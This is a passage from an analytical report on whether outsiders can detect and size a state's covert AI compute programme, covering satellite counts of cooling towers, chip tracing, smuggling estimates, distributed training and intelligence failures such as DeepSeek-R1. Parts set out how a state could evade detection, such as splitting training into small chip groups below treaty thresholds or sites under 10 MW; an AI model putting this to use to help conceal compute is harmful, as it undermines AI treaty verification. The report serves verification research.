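One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model converts these measurements into 210.5 megawatts of cooling, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which works out at 212 megawatts. The programme would need five to seven such towers, and anyone with a satellite image at 30-centimetre resolution could count the fans.

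There could well be more towers than that. Epoch AI's entry for Omaha lists only 79 megawatts of computing equipment per building, less than half of what seven of these towers could cool. Spare towers might explain the gap. At Omaha's ratio of seven towers per building, 100,000 H100s would fill nearly two buildings, with about 13 towers.

Epoch AI runs the same calculation in reverse to estimate an unknown site. If the owner has not disclosed which chips the power is feeding, Epoch AI looks at which chips that company was buying about three months earlier. It also checks its estimates against permits and company statements where they exist. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

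The cooling model is less certain than the Omaha match suggests. Manufacturers' specifications imply that the real capacity could be between half and twice the estimate. In the cases Epoch AI could check against other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure, but Epoch AI had partly tuned the model on those cases. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

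### How much of the world's compute has Epoch AI found?

The database's coverage has grown quickly, from 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025 to 86 sites with an estimated 44% by September 2026. The database had 96 sites by late November, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at its sites and the total in the world.

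Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the half missing from its data is not a measure of what satellites cannot see. Data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold much of that half.

China is a bigger gap in the data for anyone worried about a rival's programme. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, shows only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Chinese companies certainly have more than three large data centres. American permits often give the number of generators, the floor plan and the owner, but researchers outside China may not find equivalent Chinese documents online.

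Even in the United States, Epoch AI usually starts with a written clue. After The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite pictures of the county for cleared land. They found the buildings and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's halls in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also used similarities in building design to confirm the addresses of American data centres, though it warns that aerial pictures can be out of date and that an address may belong to another building on the campus.

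Searching a whole country without such clues is a much larger job. Commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, one set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million, and pictures sharp enough to count fans would probably cost far more. Most research groups couldn't afford that, but a large government could, and it also has its own satellites. Infrared is less suitable for a search, because one of SatVu's scenes covers only 16 square kilometres and covering China would take 600,000 scenes. It makes more sense to look for new construction in cheap pictures first, then buy sharp or infrared pictures of promising sites.

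### How small can a site be before satellites miss it?

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program in 2025 that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or something else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail.

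Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites, which affects how reliable a perfect score is. If there were 20, a program that finds only 86% of such sites on average would still find all of them about 5% of the time. They also do not give the rate of false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million buildings, and analysts would have to check each one.

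Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, use the result to study how small a data centre could be before an AI treaty became unenforceable. They combine it with evidence on cooling equipment and on electricity use, which is roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table gives their assessment for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate load | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks similar | Can satellites find it? |
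|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or very large chiller plants | Large bitcoin mines and some heavy industry | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of the same size, but many industrial loads | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices | Unreliably |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | No |

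Cooling accounts for the change between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs some 2,000 square metres of floor, and towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the builder can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container cooled by air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

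The number of candidates grows as well. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An intelligence agency could study a list of 1,325 sites one by one. Pilz and Heim thought their count of the larger sites was probably too low, because it missed some company-owned and Chinese ones, and there has been a lot of construction since.

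Aircraft and drones would give closer views than satellites, but a state can keep them out of its airspace, and they show only the outside of a building. Sensors that pick up the vibration of fans and compressors have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 rests on a single analysis by Clymer, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit is best read as an estimate of what outsiders can do with public methods. Concealment would make data centres of any size harder to find.

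### More compute from the same building

Satellite pictures help a rival estimate a data centre's power use, but the rival mostly wants to know its compute, and the relation between the two is changing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts to run them, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. By the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each, so compute would grow to about 4.5 times its current level while power use grew by two-thirds.

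The change is more pronounced when each building is considered separately. The table divides each building's assumed power use, 79 megawatts, by the compute that building adds.

| Omaha building | Starts work | H100-equivalents added | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 0.26 |
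| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 0.20 |

Building 5 would have ten times the compute of Building 1 on the same power. An analyst who counted cooling towers but guessed the wrong generation of chips could misjudge a building's compute by a factor of ten. The figures for 2028 are uncertain because construction had not started on either building in May 2026, and Epoch AI has to assume which chips Google will install.

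At Building 1's ratio, 10 megawatts of computing equipment provides about 5,000 H100-equivalents, and at Building 5's it would provide about 50,000. So if satellites do start to miss sites below 10 megawatts, the compute they can miss in one building will have grown tenfold in four years.

Chinese chips currently use more power than American chips for the same compute. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's compute on 18% of its power. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 megawatts in early 2028, or a slightly worse 2.5 kilowatts each. As long as China depends on such chips, it has to build more, and more visibly, to match a given amount of American compute.

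Companies have so far used better chips to get more compute, not to build smaller sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for compute doubles every seven. Power per unit of compute at the record sites therefore falls by about 30% a year, but their total power more than doubles. A programme has to keep up with that growth to stay at the frontier. If a government divided the 7.4 gigawatts of Berg and Ho's project equally among 100 sites, each would still draw 74 megawatts, more than seven times the size that Clymer's program could find.

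## How much computing power could a state hide?

A national AI programme needs AI chips, whether it occupies one site or a hundred, and very few companies can make them. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many chips have been made and subtract those with a known owner to find how many are unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of data centres for this reason. They think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, but only "if they have the chips to begin with".

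### Counting chips at the source

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on the same few suppliers. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses those machines to make nearly all advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies those dies with data. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into a finished chip.

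Koopmanschap and Barten think the chip industry is concentrated enough that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, if they agreed to. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

Without such an agreement, outsiders depend on company accounts and sales records. Sales records give some assurance even against secret state projects, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A classified programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point in the supply chain. Under the treaty, international inspectors could check samples of the records instead of reading them all.

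Few companies make advanced chips, so outsiders can count the chips, but their count can still be wrong. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC, the company an outside counter would check first, helped to produce over three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules.

### Untraced chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten do the subtraction with Epoch AI's ownership figures, which run to the end of 2025. They describe the units as chips, but the figures must be in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total.

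| | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to Chinese buyers as a group | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |

The last two rows make up the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not traced to a particular company. A chip is usually untraced because no analyst has yet matched it to its owner from public documents. Most of the "other" chips probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories and projects backed by non-US governments. The largest of the smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centres and does not hide them.

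Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Under that limit, a hidden site could still be as big as Colossus 2.

The limit also applies only to hidden chips. Epoch AI counts a cloud company's chips as belonging to that company even when another developer rents them, and its ownership figures do not show which country the chips are in. Even a perfect count would therefore not reveal secret work on rented chips.

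Timing adds another gap, because chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use until weeks or months later. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 1.9 million a month. If the delay were only one month, the chips sold but not yet in use would outnumber the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

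Those shipments also make the table out of date. By the end of 2026 the world total should be at least 43 million, not counting that year's chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the amount of new computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If analysts keep tracing the same share of chips, the number they cannot trace will grow just as quickly.

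### Smuggled chips

The United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied some anyway. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argued that the smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

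Epoch AI combines two methods to make this estimate. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

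The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed, and this is where most of the uncertainty comes from. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of it, but accepts anything from 10% to 80%. It bases the assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 130,000 of the allegedly missing H100-equivalents did reach China:

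- If investigators found 80% of the smuggling, the total is about 160,000.
- If they found 25%, it is 520,000.
- If they found 10%, it is 1.3 million.

Epoch AI's full calculation on this side gives a median of 530,000.

The other method estimates sales inside China, where it is legal to sell the smuggled chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and Epoch AI uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

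Two earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS researchers estimated that about 136,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 17,000 to 772,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took part of its dealer model from CNAS, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

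Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Individual shipments are much harder to follow. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, around 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro case.

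American officials have also hidden location trackers in AI chip shipments, but only in selected shipments under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, which relays the accounts of two people with direct knowledge. The trackers therefore cannot help to count shipments that nobody suspected.

The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded their sale, so counting them as China's only moves them between rows of the table. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute to the 1.12 million gives China about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9% of the total. In a separate study of customs data, Epoch AI found that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including China's own chips. The two studies cover slightly different periods, but they suggest that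 outsiders know China's total to within a factor of about two. Outsiders know much less about where in China the smuggled chips are.

Neither figure includes the chips Chinese companies have abroad. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that a gap in the export rules let chip makers sell to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. It says the number sold is unclear, though orders from Southeast Asia have surged. American intelligence can find chips more easily in a Malaysian data centre than in Inner Mongolia, but it may be just as hard to learn who is using them.

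### Chips made in China

A foreign government cannot read Huawei's delivery records as it might Nvidia's, and a Chinese programme could take chips straight from the factory. Outsiders therefore estimate China's chip production from the supply of the scarcest component, currently high-bandwidth memory.

Epoch AI does this for Huawei's 2026 output by matching each supply of memory to the chips that could use it:

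| Source of memory | Huawei chips it could supply |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled memory | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, which matches what Huawei expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. The chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so together they have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

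Huawei's output is small by American standards but large compared with a covert programme. At the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would reach 6% of Nvidia's output, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if Nvidia ships what Epoch AI expects. That is half a million more than the central estimate, so the uncertainty in a single year's production is several times the size of the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's public data.

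A programme that used these chips would be easier to detect in other ways, because they need so much power. At the ratio of power to computing capacity at Huawei's Horinger site, half a million H100-equivalents would need about a gigawatt.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten write that if a state tries to conceal its sites, outsiders cannot fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They add that a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, and that researchers have hardly studied the question. They have no example of such a hidden site.

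Horinger shows how visible a site near the top of that range is when its owner does not try to hide it. Epoch AI dated the start of work there from an official ceremony in October 2023. It used satellite pictures to judge that individual buildings were running, because the fans on their cooling towers appear as coloured smears when the blades are turning. It also took water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside as evidence. A state hiding a similar site would not hold an official ceremony, but it would still have to remove the same amount of heat.

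With Berg and Ho's assumptions about training, it is possible to work out what hidden clusters of these sizes could do in 100 days. For 100,000 H100s the sum is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is nearly twice the compute behind the largest model known in July 2025, but about 1/300 of the training run that Berg and Ho imagine for a national project. A cluster of 10,000 could perform 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three or four times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. So a state might hide enough compute to reproduce a recent frontier model, but not enough to match a rival that spends openly on the scale of the Apollo programme.

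A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would also have taken almost 6% of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. Chinese developers are already short of chips, and some of them might notice the loss.

### One model, many sites

A state could train a model across several sites. In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same version of the model. After each batch of training data, they calculate how to adjust it, share the results and update the model together. The chips exchange so much data so often that developers prefer to keep them in one building.

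Distributed training, which trains one model across several sites, reduces this traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips has its own full copy of the model and updates it many times independently. The groups then exchange and combine their changes, and repeat the process. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) finds that training this way usually adds little to the total compute. The extra compute becomes significant when there are many groups with little memory and slow connections. These results come from a simulator, and nobody knows exactly how much extra compute a frontier model would need.

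Parshall considers a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which needs about 20,000 H100s. In one place, the chips would draw about 32 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect the site. Only around fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity that a load of that size might go unnoticed, so inspectors could check those too. But the chips could also be spread across 1,250 groups of 16, the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each group would use about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households, and would be far too small for satellites to detect.

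Electricity companies might still find them. Parshall calculates that a group of 16 chips would stand out on a household meter, so a hidden group would have to be on a commercial or industrial one. Of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings, only about 943,000 use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and very few of those draw power at a constant rate day and night. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

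Utilities have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates they had about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%.

This evidence is encouraging for a government looking for private offenders on its own grid, or for inspectors admitted to a country under a treaty. It is much less helpful to a rival, which has no access to the meters. Even with access, inspectors could not use grid data to directly detect chips behind the meter of a much larger customer, so they would have to visit in person. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the American workplace safety regulator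 carries out now.

Dividing a programme among several sites has a drawback for the state, because an outsider needs to find only one of them to learn that the programme exists. Suppose inspectors visit suspicious buildings at random, recognise a covert site whenever they enter one, and want a 95% chance of finding at least one. With one covert site, they have to visit 95% of the buildings. With 10 sites they have to visit 26%, with 100 sites 3%, and with 1,000 sites 0.3%. But the list of suspicious buildings is much longer for small sites than for large ones, so the number of visits may not fall as steeply as these percentages.

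Each site also brings in more people who might talk, such as technicians, electricians, landlords and delivery drivers. If each site independently has a 5% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that every site stays secret for that year is about 60% with ten sites and less than 1% with a hundred.

These figures are based on the assumption that a small site is as likely to be exposed as a large one, which is probably wrong. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less attention. If a site with a hundredth of the chips also had a hundredth of the risk of exposure, dividing the programme would make almost no difference to its secrecy. Dividing it increases the total risk if a minimum number of people must know about each site, however small the site is. Nobody has measured that minimum for data centres.

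Investigators who found one site would know that the programme exists, and perhaps what it is for, but not how large it is. To learn its size, they would still have to trace the site's suppliers and network connections to the other sites.

### The AI Futures Project's covert programme

*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, describes a deal in which the United States and China put their chips under joint supervision. The group estimates with 80% confidence that if China started diverting compute a year before the deal, and both governments acted competently, China could acquire a total of between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. Washington might still have strong suspicions, which could be enough to alarm it.

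Applied to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents of late 2025, that range comes to between 20,000 and 280,000. It overlaps with the 10,000 to 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, although their figure is for a single site and the AI Futures Project's is for a whole programme.

The scenario assumes much more computing power worldwide, about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the same shares amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The group's central estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the programme later. In one branch of the scenario, the covert programme has 500,000, or 0.25% of the world total.

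That programme would fall behind quickly if it had to do all its own research. The group expects about half of the 200 million to be used for AI research, so the covert programme would have 1/200 of the open developers' research compute. It also estimates that, once AI is speeding up AI research, cutting research compute to a tenth makes progress six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If the same rule holds for larger cuts, 1/200 of the compute makes progress about 62 times slower:

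6^(log₁₀ 200) = 6^2.3 ≈ 62

The covert programme would take five years to make the progress that the open developers make in a month. The low and high ends of the group's range give 18 months and ten years. These figures are rough, because they apply an estimate for a tenfold difference in computing power to a difference of more than a hundredfold.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a similar conclusion from the group's own modelling. The two governments could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and a programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blog's author contributed to *Plan A*, so this is not an independent check. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert programmes and remain substantially uncertain.

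### How better methods change the answer

Those estimates of long delays assume that the covert programme learns little from everyone else. But it can benefit from algorithmic progress made elsewhere, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Its staff can read published research, and its spies can steal unpublished work.

Parshall uses two rates for this progress. At today's rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 every year. Under a treaty that restricts research, it might fall by a factor of 1.5 a year. The table shows how long the hidden chips would take to match what all 200 million could do at the start, if every improvement reached the covert programme.

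| Share hidden | H100-equivalents | Years at today's rate | Years under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 5.5 | 14.8 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 6.3 | 17.0 |

The number of hidden chips matters less here than the rate of progress. The largest hidden stock is 14 times the smallest, but at today's rate a state with the largest would reach the same point only about two and a half years earlier. Restricting research would add six to eleven years. The open developers would use the same improvements on many more chips, so the covert programme would still be behind them. But if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, a state could reach it in secret without being in the lead.

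A reader of *Plan A* raised a version of this objection. By one common estimate, a human brain performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents could in principle run the equivalent of more than a million brains. The AI Futures Project replied that methods spread to covert programmes but compute does not. Its plan therefore lets the supervised stock of chips grow but tightly limits research into better methods.

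As the world's stock of AI chips grows, any hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total each year. A treaty that stopped chip production would prevent this. Half a million hidden H100-equivalents would be 0.25% of a world total of 200 million, but 2.5% if the total had stayed at its 2025 level.

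## Can a rival tell what a programme is for and how far along it is?

A rival that found every data centre in a country and counted every chip would know how large a national AI programme could be, but not what it was for. An operator can switch a data centre to another job by loading different software, and nothing outside the building has to change. The chips that train a company's next chatbot can later run it for customers, or help an army sort through drone footage.

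Very detailed power readings might show whether the chips are training a model or running one. They would not show the model's purpose, because training it to design drugs and training it to break into a rival's computer networks involve the same kinds of arithmetic.

Knowing the owner does not establish what a programme is for either. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* relays a Reuters interview in which a senior American official accused DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind a popular public chatbot, of aiding China's military and intelligence services. If the official is right, the same models have both civilian and military users, and the same chips may serve both.

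### Beijing Military City

China is building a military complex in south-west Beijing. It covers about 1,500 acres (six square kilometres), ten times the area of the Pentagon, and the Financial Times has reported signs of underground construction. Joe Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that the complex could hide a data centre for AGI. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, presents this as a personal opinion.

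Webster argues that the site would suit such a project. A military headquarters gives China a good reason for heavy security, and satellites cannot see what is underground. The complex has room to expand, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He also argues that developers would want a single huge site, though distributed training weakens that argument.

Webster adds that his own preliminary, non-specialist check found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there. He then says that China would try to conceal any evidence of a covert programme. That remark has the same flaw as Kuiken's assumption that China's best work is "behind the curtain".

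Everything Webster lists would also fit a hardened command centre, which he thinks the complex probably is. The guards, the digging and the secrecy therefore do little to show whether it is a command centre or a data centre. Analysts could get better evidence by looking for new power lines, substations and unusually warm water, because a gigawatt of chips would need a very large electricity supply and would put about a gigawatt of heat into the lake or the air. If they found none of these, a very large data centre would be less likely, though a small one might still be there. If they found them, they would know that the army had a big data centre, but not whether it was for logistics, code-breaking or AGI.

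### Reading purpose from documents

Analysts can also look for a government's purpose in what its officials and researchers write, but they disagree about what the Chinese documents show. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that China appears to have different goals in AI from the United States. Chan told Congress much the same. Lohn said Chinese companies want the widest reach, so they give away models that are good enough for many uses. He warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on frontier models.

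The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes almost the opposite view, describing AGI as a "top-priority project" in the Party's technology planning. It points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry helped set up in 2020. Both accounts can be partly true, since companies may pursue customers while state institutes pursue AGI. But an American president who read only one account would form a very different idea of China's intentions depending on which one it was.

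Military writing is another source of evidence. In January 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, printed a full-page article on how AGI would change war. The introduction to an English version, *PLA Daily Translation*, argues that such articles are an underused clue. It warns that Washington risks needless escalation if it overestimates China's ambitions and being caught off guard if it underestimates them. The article is good evidence that Chinese officers think about AGI, but it doesn't show that China is building it, because officers also write about many weapons that nobody is building.

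Scientific papers give more direct evidence of what researchers are working on. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* concludes from published studies that China is actively researching general AI, with the greatest concentration around Beijing. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* finds that leading state-funded institutes are exploring a different route to AGI, in which an AI system learns by acting in a real environment. Their main test bed is the city of Wuhan. An analyst who looked only for giant data centres might miss this work, though it may not succeed.

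### Arnold's four problems

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It works only if each state notices when a rival is getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can do this. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he identifies four problems:

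- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor proxies for progress.
- Progress may come in bursts too fast for foreign observers.
- Many laboratories at many sites do the work, so there is too much to watch.
- Watching requires spying, which can itself provoke the other side.

Arnold fears both false alarms and missed threats. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was trying to build superintelligence, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service. That mistake could lead to sabotage. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and Washington would fail to respond to a real threat.

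### DeepSeek-R1 and the trouble with proxies

Arnold's main example of a poor proxy is DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. Within a week the company's app was the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Americans had not expected a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips to come so close to their own best models.

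Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's progress, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise*. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used the company's chatbot by autumn 2024. Much of the work of American intelligence agencies is classified, so it is hard to know whether they missed DeepSeek's progress or saw it and failed to convince anyone senior that it was important.

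Tim Fist testified to the House science committee that the first American reaction to DeepSeek's model relied only on the company's own analysis of what the model could do. He wants the government to have a team that can predict the abilities of unreleased foreign models from research papers, code and other indirect signs.

Yet much about R1 was predictable. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that the model's cost and performance followed long-running trends, and that the only surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had achieved them. DeepSeek's models were broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. The company had not hidden its aims or methods. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked about pursuing AGI in interviews in 2023, and the company published technical papers on its V2 model in May 2024 and on V3, the model underlying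 R1, that December.

The V3 paper was also the source of the claim that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million, as Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* explains. The paper reports 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This figure covers the final training run, not the earlier experiments, the staff or the purchase of the chips.

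A satellite could have detected little of this. About 2,000 chips could do the 2,788,000 chip-hours of work in 58 days. If an H800 uses as much power as an H100, they would need about three megawatts, and Clymer's program for finding data centres missed a 3.2-megawatt site. Business reporting was more useful. By mid-2022 DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced in the world. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, which was a good reason to include High-Flyer in any list of potential AI developers.

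After DeepSeek published its models and methods, American researchers could test them and reproduce some of the results, which disproved early claims that the whole thing was propaganda. But outsiders still disagreed about how many chips the company had. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated 50,000 chips of the H100's generation plus 10,000 A100s. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on banned H100s. DeepSeek's design supports its own account to some extent, because many of its improvements suit chips with slow connections, such as H800s, but the company could also own other chips.

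Warning therefore failed in the case of R1, but the shock was smaller than it seemed. A Hoover Institution study counts a new capability as a strategic surprise if decision-makers do not expect it and it alters the balance of power. Decision-makers did not expect R1, but it is much less clear that it altered the balance of power, since American companies already had better models.

Arnold's general point still holds. At Parshall's figure for the current rate of algorithmic progress, a rival that counted chips perfectly but ignored methods would underestimate progress by a factor of three after one year and nine after two. It could correct for this by assuming that methods keep improving at the usual rate, but then it would miss any sudden acceleration.

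### Progress that developers choose to reveal

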